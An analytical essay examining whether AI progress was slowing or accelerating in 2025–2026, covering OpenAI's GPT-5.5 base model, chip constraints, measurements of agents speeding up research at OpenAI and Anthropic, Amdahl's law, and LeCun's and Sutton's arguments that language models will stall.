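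RL could not remain a small share of training compute for long. By one estimate that Epoch cites, companies could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. If it starts at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it equals pretraining after two increases, or eight months. The next tenfold increase would then multiply total training compute by more than five. Epoch wrote in September 2025 that such growth probably couldn't continue for much more than a year, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs. OpenAI would therefore have wanted a better base model ready by 2026 even if nothing had gone wrong with the old one.

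### Was GPT-5.5 the first new base model since GPT-4.5?

The Next Web called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5" but gave no source. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, confirms that GPT-5.5 was fully retrained, stating that it "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The document doesn't establish how OpenAI made earlier models.

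GPT-5.2 is the difficult case. When it came out, OpenAI said it had made "improvements across the board, including in pretraining", as *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports. An executive told Fortune (2025) that the company had been building it "for many months". Brockman, asked how the models of December 2025 became so much better at programming, gave much of the credit to "better base models". The knowledge cutoff also moved from September 2024 for GPT-5.1 to August 2025 for GPT-5.2.

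None of this proves that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.2 from scratch. Between pretraining and the final stages, developers often train a model further on a smaller set of high-quality data, a step Dubois calls mid-training. A company could use this step to add a year of recent text to an old base model. The date is weak evidence in the other direction too. brokencode and super256 discuss this on the forum Hacker News, where one of them points out that a company can train any number of new models on the same old data.

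Their discussion also shows how a careful claim became a loose one. It includes SemiAnalysis's claim that since GPT-4o, OpenAI had not finished any full-scale pretraining run that was both successful and "broadly deployed for a new frontier model". GPT-4.5 was a full-scale run, so it must have failed one of the other conditions. A smaller new base model would not count, because the claim covers only full-scale runs.

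The same firm's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's "first new scale up in pre-training since the failed GPT-4.5", and added "sorry garlic doesn't count". Fortune repeats a report by The Information that Garlic was GPT-5.2's code name. Some outside analysts think the name belonged to a slightly later model, because The Information was still describing Garlic as unfinished nine days before GPT-5.2 came out. Either way, the remark about Garlic makes sense only if Garlic involved some new pretraining but was not a bigger run.

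So GPT-5.5 was probably OpenAI's first *larger* pretraining effort since GPT-4.5, but it may well not have been the first new one. The Information also reported in December 2025 that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that while developing Garlic, OpenAI had solved key problems with pretraining. If so, the difficult period for base models ran from about mid-2024 to late 2025, and better pretraining was already contributing to progress when Pachocki said the pace was rising.

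"Fully retrained" is also slightly misleading because GPT-5.5 learned from GPT-5.4's output, even though it did not start from that model's internal numbers. According to OpenAI's training summary, the company used GPT-5.4, among other models, to write some of GPT-5.5's training data.

### What Brockman said about Spud

OpenAI's code name for GPT-5.5 was Spud. In the 1 April interview, Brockman described it as "a new base, as a new pre-train", with "maybe two years worth of research" behind it. Two years earlier, OpenAI was about to release GPT-4o.

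On launch day, Big Technology Podcast host Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether OpenAI had planned the model two years earlier. Brockman said that the company did plan over very long periods, but that it combined "many research ideas and bets on a variety of timescales", according to *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026). He did not mean that one training run took two years. Some of the training data dates from as late as February 2026, so OpenAI was still adding material two months before the release.

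Brockman had spent most of the previous 18 months on the company's chips and on the software that lets large training runs use them. GPT-4.5 had shown the need for that work, because no single cluster was big enough for the run. OpenAI had to spread it over several, and Tootoonchian said the company could not have used the same software as for GPT-4. For the next tenfold increase, he wanted better fault tolerance, so that a run could continue when some of its chips failed. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a run on 100,000 of them would have about 55 failures a day.

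Brockman also said OpenAI no longer makes its models as large as it can. The company has to run each model millions of times during RL and again for customers, so it looks for the best combination of intelligence and running cost. The size of the pretraining run is therefore a worse guide to progress than it was when GPT-4 was trained.

The delay between an idea and a product may be the simplest reason progress looks slow from inside OpenAI. When o1 surprised users in September 2024, more than a year had passed since Pachocki's first convincing results with reasoning models.

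### Could GPT-5.5 do for reasoning what GPT-4o did?

The Decoder guessed that the "likely reasoning" behind Pachocki's forecast was that GPT-5.5 would support new reasoning models, as GPT-4o had, but Pachocki had not said this himself.

Brockman's comments fit this quite well. He said the first release would be "an early version of what we have coming" and that OpenAI would do much more of each training step. On launch day he expected larger improvements within the next few months. OpenAI's training summary covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so by July the company was treating GPT-5.5 as the first of a family.

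OpenAI may also have had little time to apply RL to the new base model before the launch. On 1 April, Kantrowitz cited a report in The Information from a few weeks earlier that the company had finished pretraining Spud. Kan and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5 within weeks of that. If the report was right about the timing, most of the benefit from RL was still to come. But OpenAI could have started RL on an unfinished version, or the report could have come out some time after pretraining ended.

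However, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 probably overstates the improvement that would follow GPT-5.5. GPT-4o came out without the kind of reasoning training that produced o1, so the o-series got the full benefit of a new method. GPT-5.5 was already a reasoning model when it came out, so OpenAI could extend RL to longer tasks and to subjects where answers are harder to check, but could not introduce it as a new method again.

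GPT-4.5 is also a reason for caution, since it was a stronger base model than GPT-4o but no well-known series of reasoning models followed from it. The main obstacle was probably the cost of running such a large model often enough for RL. By 2026 OpenAI had better hardware for this. It trained GPT-5.5 with Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 systems and says the model produces text as quickly as GPT-5.4. That makes The Decoder's inference more plausible for GPT-5.5 than it would have been for GPT-4.5. This was a good reason to expect strong reasoning models later in 2026, but not to expect the pace of progress to keep rising after them.

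### A shortage of chips

Brockman talked about chips more than about any training method. In the April interview, he said OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. This was partly why it was giving up video generation. The company has to order capacity 18 to 24 months ahead, sometimes more, so much of what it had in spring 2026 reflected decisions from 2024. If it ordered too little then, it could not have added more quickly.

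But OpenAI did not have less computing power than before. Epoch AI estimates, based on The Information's projections, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, most of the computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A larger pretraining run would have taken chips away from those experiments.

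OpenAI was still favouring RL in 2026, if SemiAnalysis is right. OpenAI and Nvidia said that GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips. According to Kan and colleagues, only the later training used that cluster, and even that "never achieved that scale".

A chip shortage therefore explains why OpenAI put off larger base models better than it explains slow progress overall. The company used its limited chips where they produced the most improvement, and the gains after the first reasoning models suggest that it chose well. With unlimited chips it could have pursued larger base models too, and someone inside might reasonably have been frustrated that it couldn't. Brockman had a motive to stress the shortage, because he was defending enormous spending on data centres. He also expected the shortage to continue, so it gives no clear reason to expect faster progress.

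### Many small releases

OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 within nine months, and frequent releases make each improvement look small. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on real programming problems, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%, a gain that on its own would suggest progress had nearly stopped.

The total was much larger. On Epoch's capabilities index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. OpenAI made that gain in eight and a half months, and it is nearly half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took 29 months. Comparing a Pro model with an ordinary one exaggerates this somewhat. But spread over five releases, the gain averages little more than two points each, which few users would notice.

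Some outside analysts think OpenAI's releases also make it hard to see when a new base model arrives. They think OpenAI keeps adding RL to an old base model until it is almost as good as its successor, then releases the successor with just enough RL to outperform it. If so, GPT-5.4 was an old base model near its limit and GPT-5.5 a new one near its starting point, which would explain why a large investment in pretraining produced such modest gains on some tests. This is a guess, inferred mostly from prices and knowledge cutoffs.

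Dubois described how steady progress could feel sudden to users. An agent has some chance of making a mistake every few minutes, and over a long task those chances add up. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. With a 2% chance of error at each step, the agent finishes correctly 13% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 37%, and halving it again, to 61%. A programmer who trusts the agent only when it succeeds more than half the time would seem to gain nothing from the first improvement, but would change how she works after the second. Dubois thought OpenAI's staff passed a threshold like this in December 2025.

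Small releases explain why the public might have thought progress was slow, but they don't explain Pachocki's view well, because he sees models before their release and can compare them with versions from a year earlier. He is more likely to have noticed the delay to larger base models, which was partly OpenAI's own problem. Dubois, who had suspected two years earlier that pretraining was reaching its limits, thought Anthropic had achieved very high performance by simply making its models bigger. If Pachocki was referring to the delay, "surprisingly slow" described OpenAI's record better than the progress of AI in general.

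## What studies of AI at work show about faster research

GPT-5.5's new base model could explain one burst of progress. For progress to keep accelerating, as Pachocki expected, something that drives it must keep growing too, and the main candidate is AI doing AI research. By the autumn of 2026, agents were doing a great deal of work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Estimates of how much this sped up research are mostly between one and a half and two times, far less than the growth in the agents' use. The speedup was probably even smaller in April, when Pachocki spoke. Studies of programmers also give some support to the reading that "slow" referred to practical results, because there is little evidence of large gains in output before 2026.

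### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI's two research goals from October 2025 differ mainly in how much work they leave to people. The AI intern, due by September 2026, would work on tasks that people define. The AI researcher, due by March 2028, would set its own questions and run experiments with less human input, according to Kahn.

On 6 September 2026, the day Pachocki's "An Alien Mind" came out, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal, "according to our measurements". OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the result. It did not name a set of tasks or a success rate below which the goal would count as missed. The definition requires only that the system "can" carry out such tasks, so a system that completed a fifth of the tasks lasting a few days would arguably qualify.

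Still, OpenAI had named a date eleven months ahead and could present a good deal of evidence when that date came. Most company leaders have a worse record with dated forecasts. This is weaker evidence about the 2028 goal, because choosing research questions is the part of the job that OpenAI's researchers hand over to AI least.

### What the agents cost and how long they run

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It values agent use at the prices outside developers pay so that it can add up work by different models, and these figures are not what the agents cost OpenAI to run.

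Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that the median on OpenAI's chart stayed near zero through February, reached about $50 a day by April and $150 by June, was flat into July, and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the jump may only reflect a higher price, since the same work costs three times as much if the price per word triples. But people also give more work to a better model, so the rise probably reflects both higher prices and more work.

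OpenAI's earlier *How agents are transforming work* (2026) avoids the problem of prices by measuring use as the amount of text that agents produce. It found that median use in OpenAI's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. But by this measure, a model that writes at greater length appears to be doing more.

The most widely repeated figure is 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization. OpenAI adds up the hours that all agents run, including agents started by other agents, and divides by eight. So for each eight-hour day a person works, agents run for a total of about 25 hours. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

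Kahn reported this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But the figure measures running time and does not establish any particular gain in productivity, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. A researcher who sets four agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer uses four times the hours to get one result. The ratio could also understate what agents do, because they often finish in minutes what takes a person hours. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same tasks, the number of agent-workdays would fall by half.

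These figures are still evidence that the agents are useful. OpenAI was short of chips, and every hour of agent time used computing power that could have gone to experiments or customers. The company would be unlikely to let its staff run agents on this scale if it got little benefit from them. But this doesn't show whether the agents make research 10% faster or three times as fast.

### Experiments, delegated tasks and success rates

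OpenAI also counted experiments, which are a closer measure of research progress than running time. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, even though OpenAI had limited some training that summer. The number rose along with the use of Codex. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even if they still wrote all the code by hand. OpenAI did not separate the two effects. The count also doesn't measure whether the extra experiments were as informative as the old ones. When an experiment takes less effort to set up, researchers can try ideas they would once have dismissed, and most of those will probably fail.

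OpenAI sorted the agents' text by phase of AI research to see what kinds of work researchers were delegating. It used Epoch AI's six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

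The amount of text is a poor guide to how much each phase matters. A decision to abandon a line of research might take one sentence, while the code to test it takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI says elsewhere in the report that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue. That statement is better evidence that agents had not taken over planning than the chart is.

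OpenAI's researchers ask each other for help less often, which is one of the more convincing signs of change at the company. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels where they seek technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Several teams had fewer people come to their office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This measure is harder to inflate than a survey because researchers don't post fewer questions to make AI look good. But it covers only one obstacle to research, getting technical help, and OpenAI doesn't say how much time that used to take.

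OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and found that success rates generally rose between January and July in several of the groups. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended research is often hard to judge, so the remaining tasks probably suit agents. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may have become better at recognizing the ones an agent can manage.

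A researcher had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of repairs. If a researcher spends 20 minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task, she still saves most of a day, but her attention limits how many agents she can use. At 20 minutes a task, she could oversee at most 24 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents the company could run. The need for correction also makes the intern less independent than its title suggests, although OpenAI's definition included the phrase "under human direction".

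OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and computing power may also become a tighter limit. It adds that the findings fit the impression "many of us have" that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

### Anthropic's figures

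Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

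The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of speed. If Claude writes 80% of a program and an engineer spends as long checking that code as he would have spent writing it, he has saved no time. The share also can't rise above 100%, so it will stop growing even if the models keep getting better.

A more ambitious measure is the share of research that AI leads. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, and the figure depends on what that word means. Anthropic says that humans supervised the work and that its own models did the rating. Generous rating alone is unlikely to explain so steep a rise, unless the raters became much more generous within six months. But the figure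 could still overstate Claude's importance, because Claude could lead many small investigations while people lead the few that determine how good the next model is.

Anthropic also tested Claude on specific research tasks. In one test, each new model is given code that trains a small AI system and asked to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written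 the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Both tests gave the agents a clear goal and a score to improve. To test judgement, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude may be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but it isn't yet a substitute for a researcher who is choosing well.

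Finally, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR had reason to distrust such answers because it had once found programmers to be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

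### Studies of programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced programmers who worked on open-source software. It randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

This trial is now mainly of historical interest, though people still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers. The programmers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before the coding agents of late 2025. METR's later study found a small speed-up. But according to Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's paper on time horizons, developers' preference for using AI had by then made a proper randomized trial impossible. Researchers therefore lost their best method for measuring the effect at about the time the effect became large. The people least willing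 to give up AI are probably those it helps most, so a study that loses them will underestimate the gain.

The most detailed later evidence comes from a medium-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told his engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) each of them completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the firm and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

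Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same that month, to remove the effect of anything firm-wide, such as a deadline. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the firm had reached by April.

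Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave an increase of about 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output roughly tripled among the quarter of developers who used AI the most, while light users saw no gain, but productive people may use more of every tool.

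Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so the firm was spending more than ten times as much on the tool for each one. The extra spending may have bought better or larger changes, and the median change did nearly double in size. But on these numbers, the growth in spending would have been a very misleading guide to the growth in output, which is a reason for caution about judging OpenAI's research by its spending on agents.

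The extra work also fell on code reviewers, as the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers undid changes stayed flat, which suggests that quality held up, although this measure would miss problems that take a long time to appear.

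AI research shows signs of the same strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific accounts probably cause it. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck there too.

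Pull requests are only a step towards software people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so the increase in software that people wanted may have been even smaller.

These studies make the practical reading of "surprisingly slow" more plausible as a description of the world. One research team chose a firm that was unusually keen on AI and put no limits on its use, and the team regards the firm's results as an upper bound. Even there, the gain took ten months to reach the target, which it did only in April 2026, the month of the press call. AI's share of the firm's pull requests rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is consistent with Greg Brockman's view that agents became much more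 useful in December. A person who judged AI by finished work would have seen little gain for most of the two years before Pachocki spoke. That includes Pachocki, since his researchers used agents only modestly at the start of 2026.

### Why a bottleneck limits the gain

The gap between activity and results has a simple arithmetical cause, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. When something speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job takes as long as before:

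speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent writing code and running experiments and 40 spent choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the first part five times as fast, those 60 days become 12, and the whole project takes 52 days, which is about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would take 40 days, which is 2.5 times as fast.

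| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

Once an AI agent is already fast, making it faster adds little, so a laboratory gains more by extending AI to new kinds of work. If AI speeds up the work it does 20-fold, raising its share of the work from 60% to 80% increases the total speed-up from 2.3 times to 4.2 times, and raising it to 95% increases the speed-up to more than 10 times.

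Amdahl's law implies that AI will bring modest gains in research speed while people still do a large part of the work, and very large gains if AI takes over most of what is left. People often use the law to argue that AI can't speed up research very much, but those who expect explosive progress can accept it too. The two sides disagree about whether models will learn to choose good research questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's tests of judgement bear on that more directly than any figure for code or running time.

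The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, so every project needs as much code as before. Kwa shows that this can't be right for Anthropic. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time and the mix were fixed, the whole job could become at most twice as fast, so code output could at most double, but it rose eightfold. Either researchers now do more of the work that AI has sped up, such as running an extra check that nobody would have bothered to code by hand, or much of the new code is unnecessary.

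Kwa's main model allows the mix to change:

researcher speed-up = M^β

Here M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers originally spent coding. With M at 8 and β at one half, researchers get 2.8 times as much done. Kwa gives reasons this might be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, which suggests AI code is wordier. Correcting for that would lower his estimate to about two. Researchers may also be writing code of little value because coding has become easy, or even fun. He settles on about 2.5, counting only the effect of coding agents, and says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

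Kwa estimates how much more productive researchers would speed up a laboratory's progress using a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing capacity raised to the power 0.45. With the same number of chips, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55). To double the pace, they would need to be 3.5 times as productive.

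Nobody has measured those exponents well, and estimates based on them differ widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain the company had observed. If Anthropic meant the fourfold gain in its survey, researchers would have to be about 40 times as productive, which Redwood Research finds hard to believe. A laboratory whose researchers became five times as productive might have doubled its pace or barely changed it, depending on which estimate is right.

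### From activity to faster progress

A more direct approach is to compare how fast the models themselves improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but many readers would have taken it to mean well short of double.

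In its study of Anthropic that autumn, which the AI Futures Project used when it shortened its forecasts, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also found that AI could not yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life".

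*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This is a useful answer to the simplest version of the Amdahl argument, but the evidence that Anthropic redacted includes the details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding.

The increases are smaller for measures closer to research progress. The text that agents produced for OpenAI's median researcher grew 56-fold in about seven months. Code per engineer at Anthropic grew eightfold over about two years. Kwa thinks this made researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which may have made progress 1.7 times as fast. The figures come from two companies and different periods, so they don't form a strict sequence, but they are still a good reason not to assume that research increased anywhere near as much as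 agent use.

A speed-up of 1.7 times would matter a great deal, raising reasoning models' yearly gain on Epoch's index from about 14 points to about 24. But if AI's contribution then stayed the same, the pace would stay at 24 points a year. For Pachocki's forecast to come true, that contribution would have to keep growing, and fast enough to offset research problems getting harder as researchers solve the easier ones. The rapid growth in activity makes this more likely, because agents are taking on new kinds of work and succeeding more often. That growth doesn't guarantee it, since a company can use ten times as many agents and get only slightly more from them, as the software firm did with its spending.

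Pachocki had seen much less of this when he made the forecast. In April 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using about $50 worth of agents a day, and the agents together ran for fewer hours than people worked. He expected AI to become a larger part of research, and by September it had. He deserves some credit, though OpenAI decides how many of its chips go to agents, so it has more control over their activity than over research results.

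## The argument that language models will stall

The Decoder ended its article on Pachocki's forecast by reporting that a growing number of AI researchers consider the big laboratories' language models a dead end. Pachocki expected OpenAI to make much larger gains on largely the same path, so "surprisingly slow" seems to support that view only when quoted without the rest of his answer.

The article named none of these researchers, but several famous ones hold some version of the view. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was already raising money for AMI Labs, a start-up that would build a different kind of AI. In January 2026 he warned in the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU (2026), where he is a professor. Richard Sutton,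 who invented many of the main techniques of RL, has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, and Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor at OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

All three have a financial stake in the idea that today's models lack something. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, and Sutskever's company $3 billion, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton mentions that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. Their statements warrant the same skepticism as Pachocki's, so it makes more sense to look at the arguments.

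### Predicting text and predicting the world

In a lecture on 1 April 2026, LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts what will happen if it takes a given action, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In symbols:

next state of the world = f(current state, action)

A machine with a good f can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action with the best result. LeCun said that almost none of the agents then in use could predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. He called the expectation that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He called for systems that learn intuitive physics from video, keep a consistent memory and plan, in a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

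Sutton made a related argument in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said language models learn what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen. For example, a model trained on thousands of repair manuals can predict what a mechanic would write next, but that training doesn't correct the model when a real engine does something else.

Patel objected that language models already predict the next word, and that training corrects those predictions. Sutton answered that the next word is what the model itself should say, not the world's response. That is a good reply about pretraining, but it applies much less to an agent trained with RL. When an agent runs a program and gets an error message, the message is the world's response, and the training favours actions that worked. Sutton accepted that a model can have a real goal in mathematics,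 such as finding a proof. He thought the physical world was different because a system there has to learn the consequences of its actions.

If language models couldn't form world models, they should have done badly in 2026 in any unfamiliar environment whose rules they had to discover. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, run by ARC Prize, tests this with turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model solved nearly all of the games and, on 96% of levels, needed fewer actions than the median person who had finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could solve the games.

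GPT-6 Astra's notes described the games' mechanics as compact logical rules. In a separate set-up where it could write code, it built a simulation of a maze with moving guards and checked the simulation's predictions against what happened. This is very close to what LeCun said agents could not do. His description may have been fair in April, but it was wrong for at least some environments by September.

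ARC Prize says these environments are much simpler than the real world because their rules are fixed and involve no randomness. LeCun's main concern is noisy physical data. In July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. He blamed this limitation for the lack of fully self-driving cars and domestic robots. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that claim. Pachocki agrees with part of it. In The Transcript Desk's version of his April podcast interview, he was optimistic about robotics but expected it to take longer than "virtual AI".

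LeCun could be right about factories and kitchens without weakening Pachocki's forecast much. AI research happens mostly in software, so a model that is very bad at handling physical objects could still speed up work on its successor.

### Learning after training

"The weights never change," Sutton says of language models in the Sequoia Capital podcast. Weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a model normally keeps the same ones however many people use it. Sutton and Khurram Javed, his co-founder and former student, think this is a fatal flaw because of the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it. Every mind therefore relies on approximations and has to keep correcting them for the part of the world it is in. No training set can include, for example, what a particular colleague is thinking today.

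Simply updating the weights after each experience causes "catastrophic forgetting". A model stores its knowledge across shared weights, so changing them to fit one new example can damage much of what it learned earlier. Sutton would give every weight its own step size, which sets how far an update can move it, and have the system learn those step sizes. Most would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge. His algorithm also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety the network started with.

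Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods. He concedes that the coding tool Cursor already updates some of its models from use, though in batches of data pooled from many people. A programmer can't use that process to teach her own copy something specific.

Pachocki agrees that continual learning is the goal but denies that OpenAI is neglecting it. Asked about the start-ups pursuing it, he said he was "a little confused". He attributed the excitement about GPT models since the GPT-3 paper to their ability to learn "in context", meaning from the text they are given. If a user shows a model three invoices with the right accounting codes, it can often assign the right code to a fourth, although its weights have not changed. Pachocki said that OpenAI uses RL partly to make this kind of learning more efficient, and called continual learning "the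 thing we're building".

Some of this disagreement is about definitions, but there is a practical difference. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it loses what it learned there unless something saves it. Agents therefore keep notes and use "compaction", which replaces a long history with a shorter version. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting when it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 98.6% with OpenAI's compaction and a record of its earlier reasoning. The model's weights were the same in both cases, which supports Pachocki's view that a model can learn much more without changes to its weights.

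### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models improve with practice. The models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that they probably haven't memorized it. Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game, takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. The models get the rules and can keep notes between playthroughs. Only the last few playthroughs count, so they can use the earlier ones to experiment.

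Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), and they strongly favoured the sceptics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. Newer models beat those from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level.

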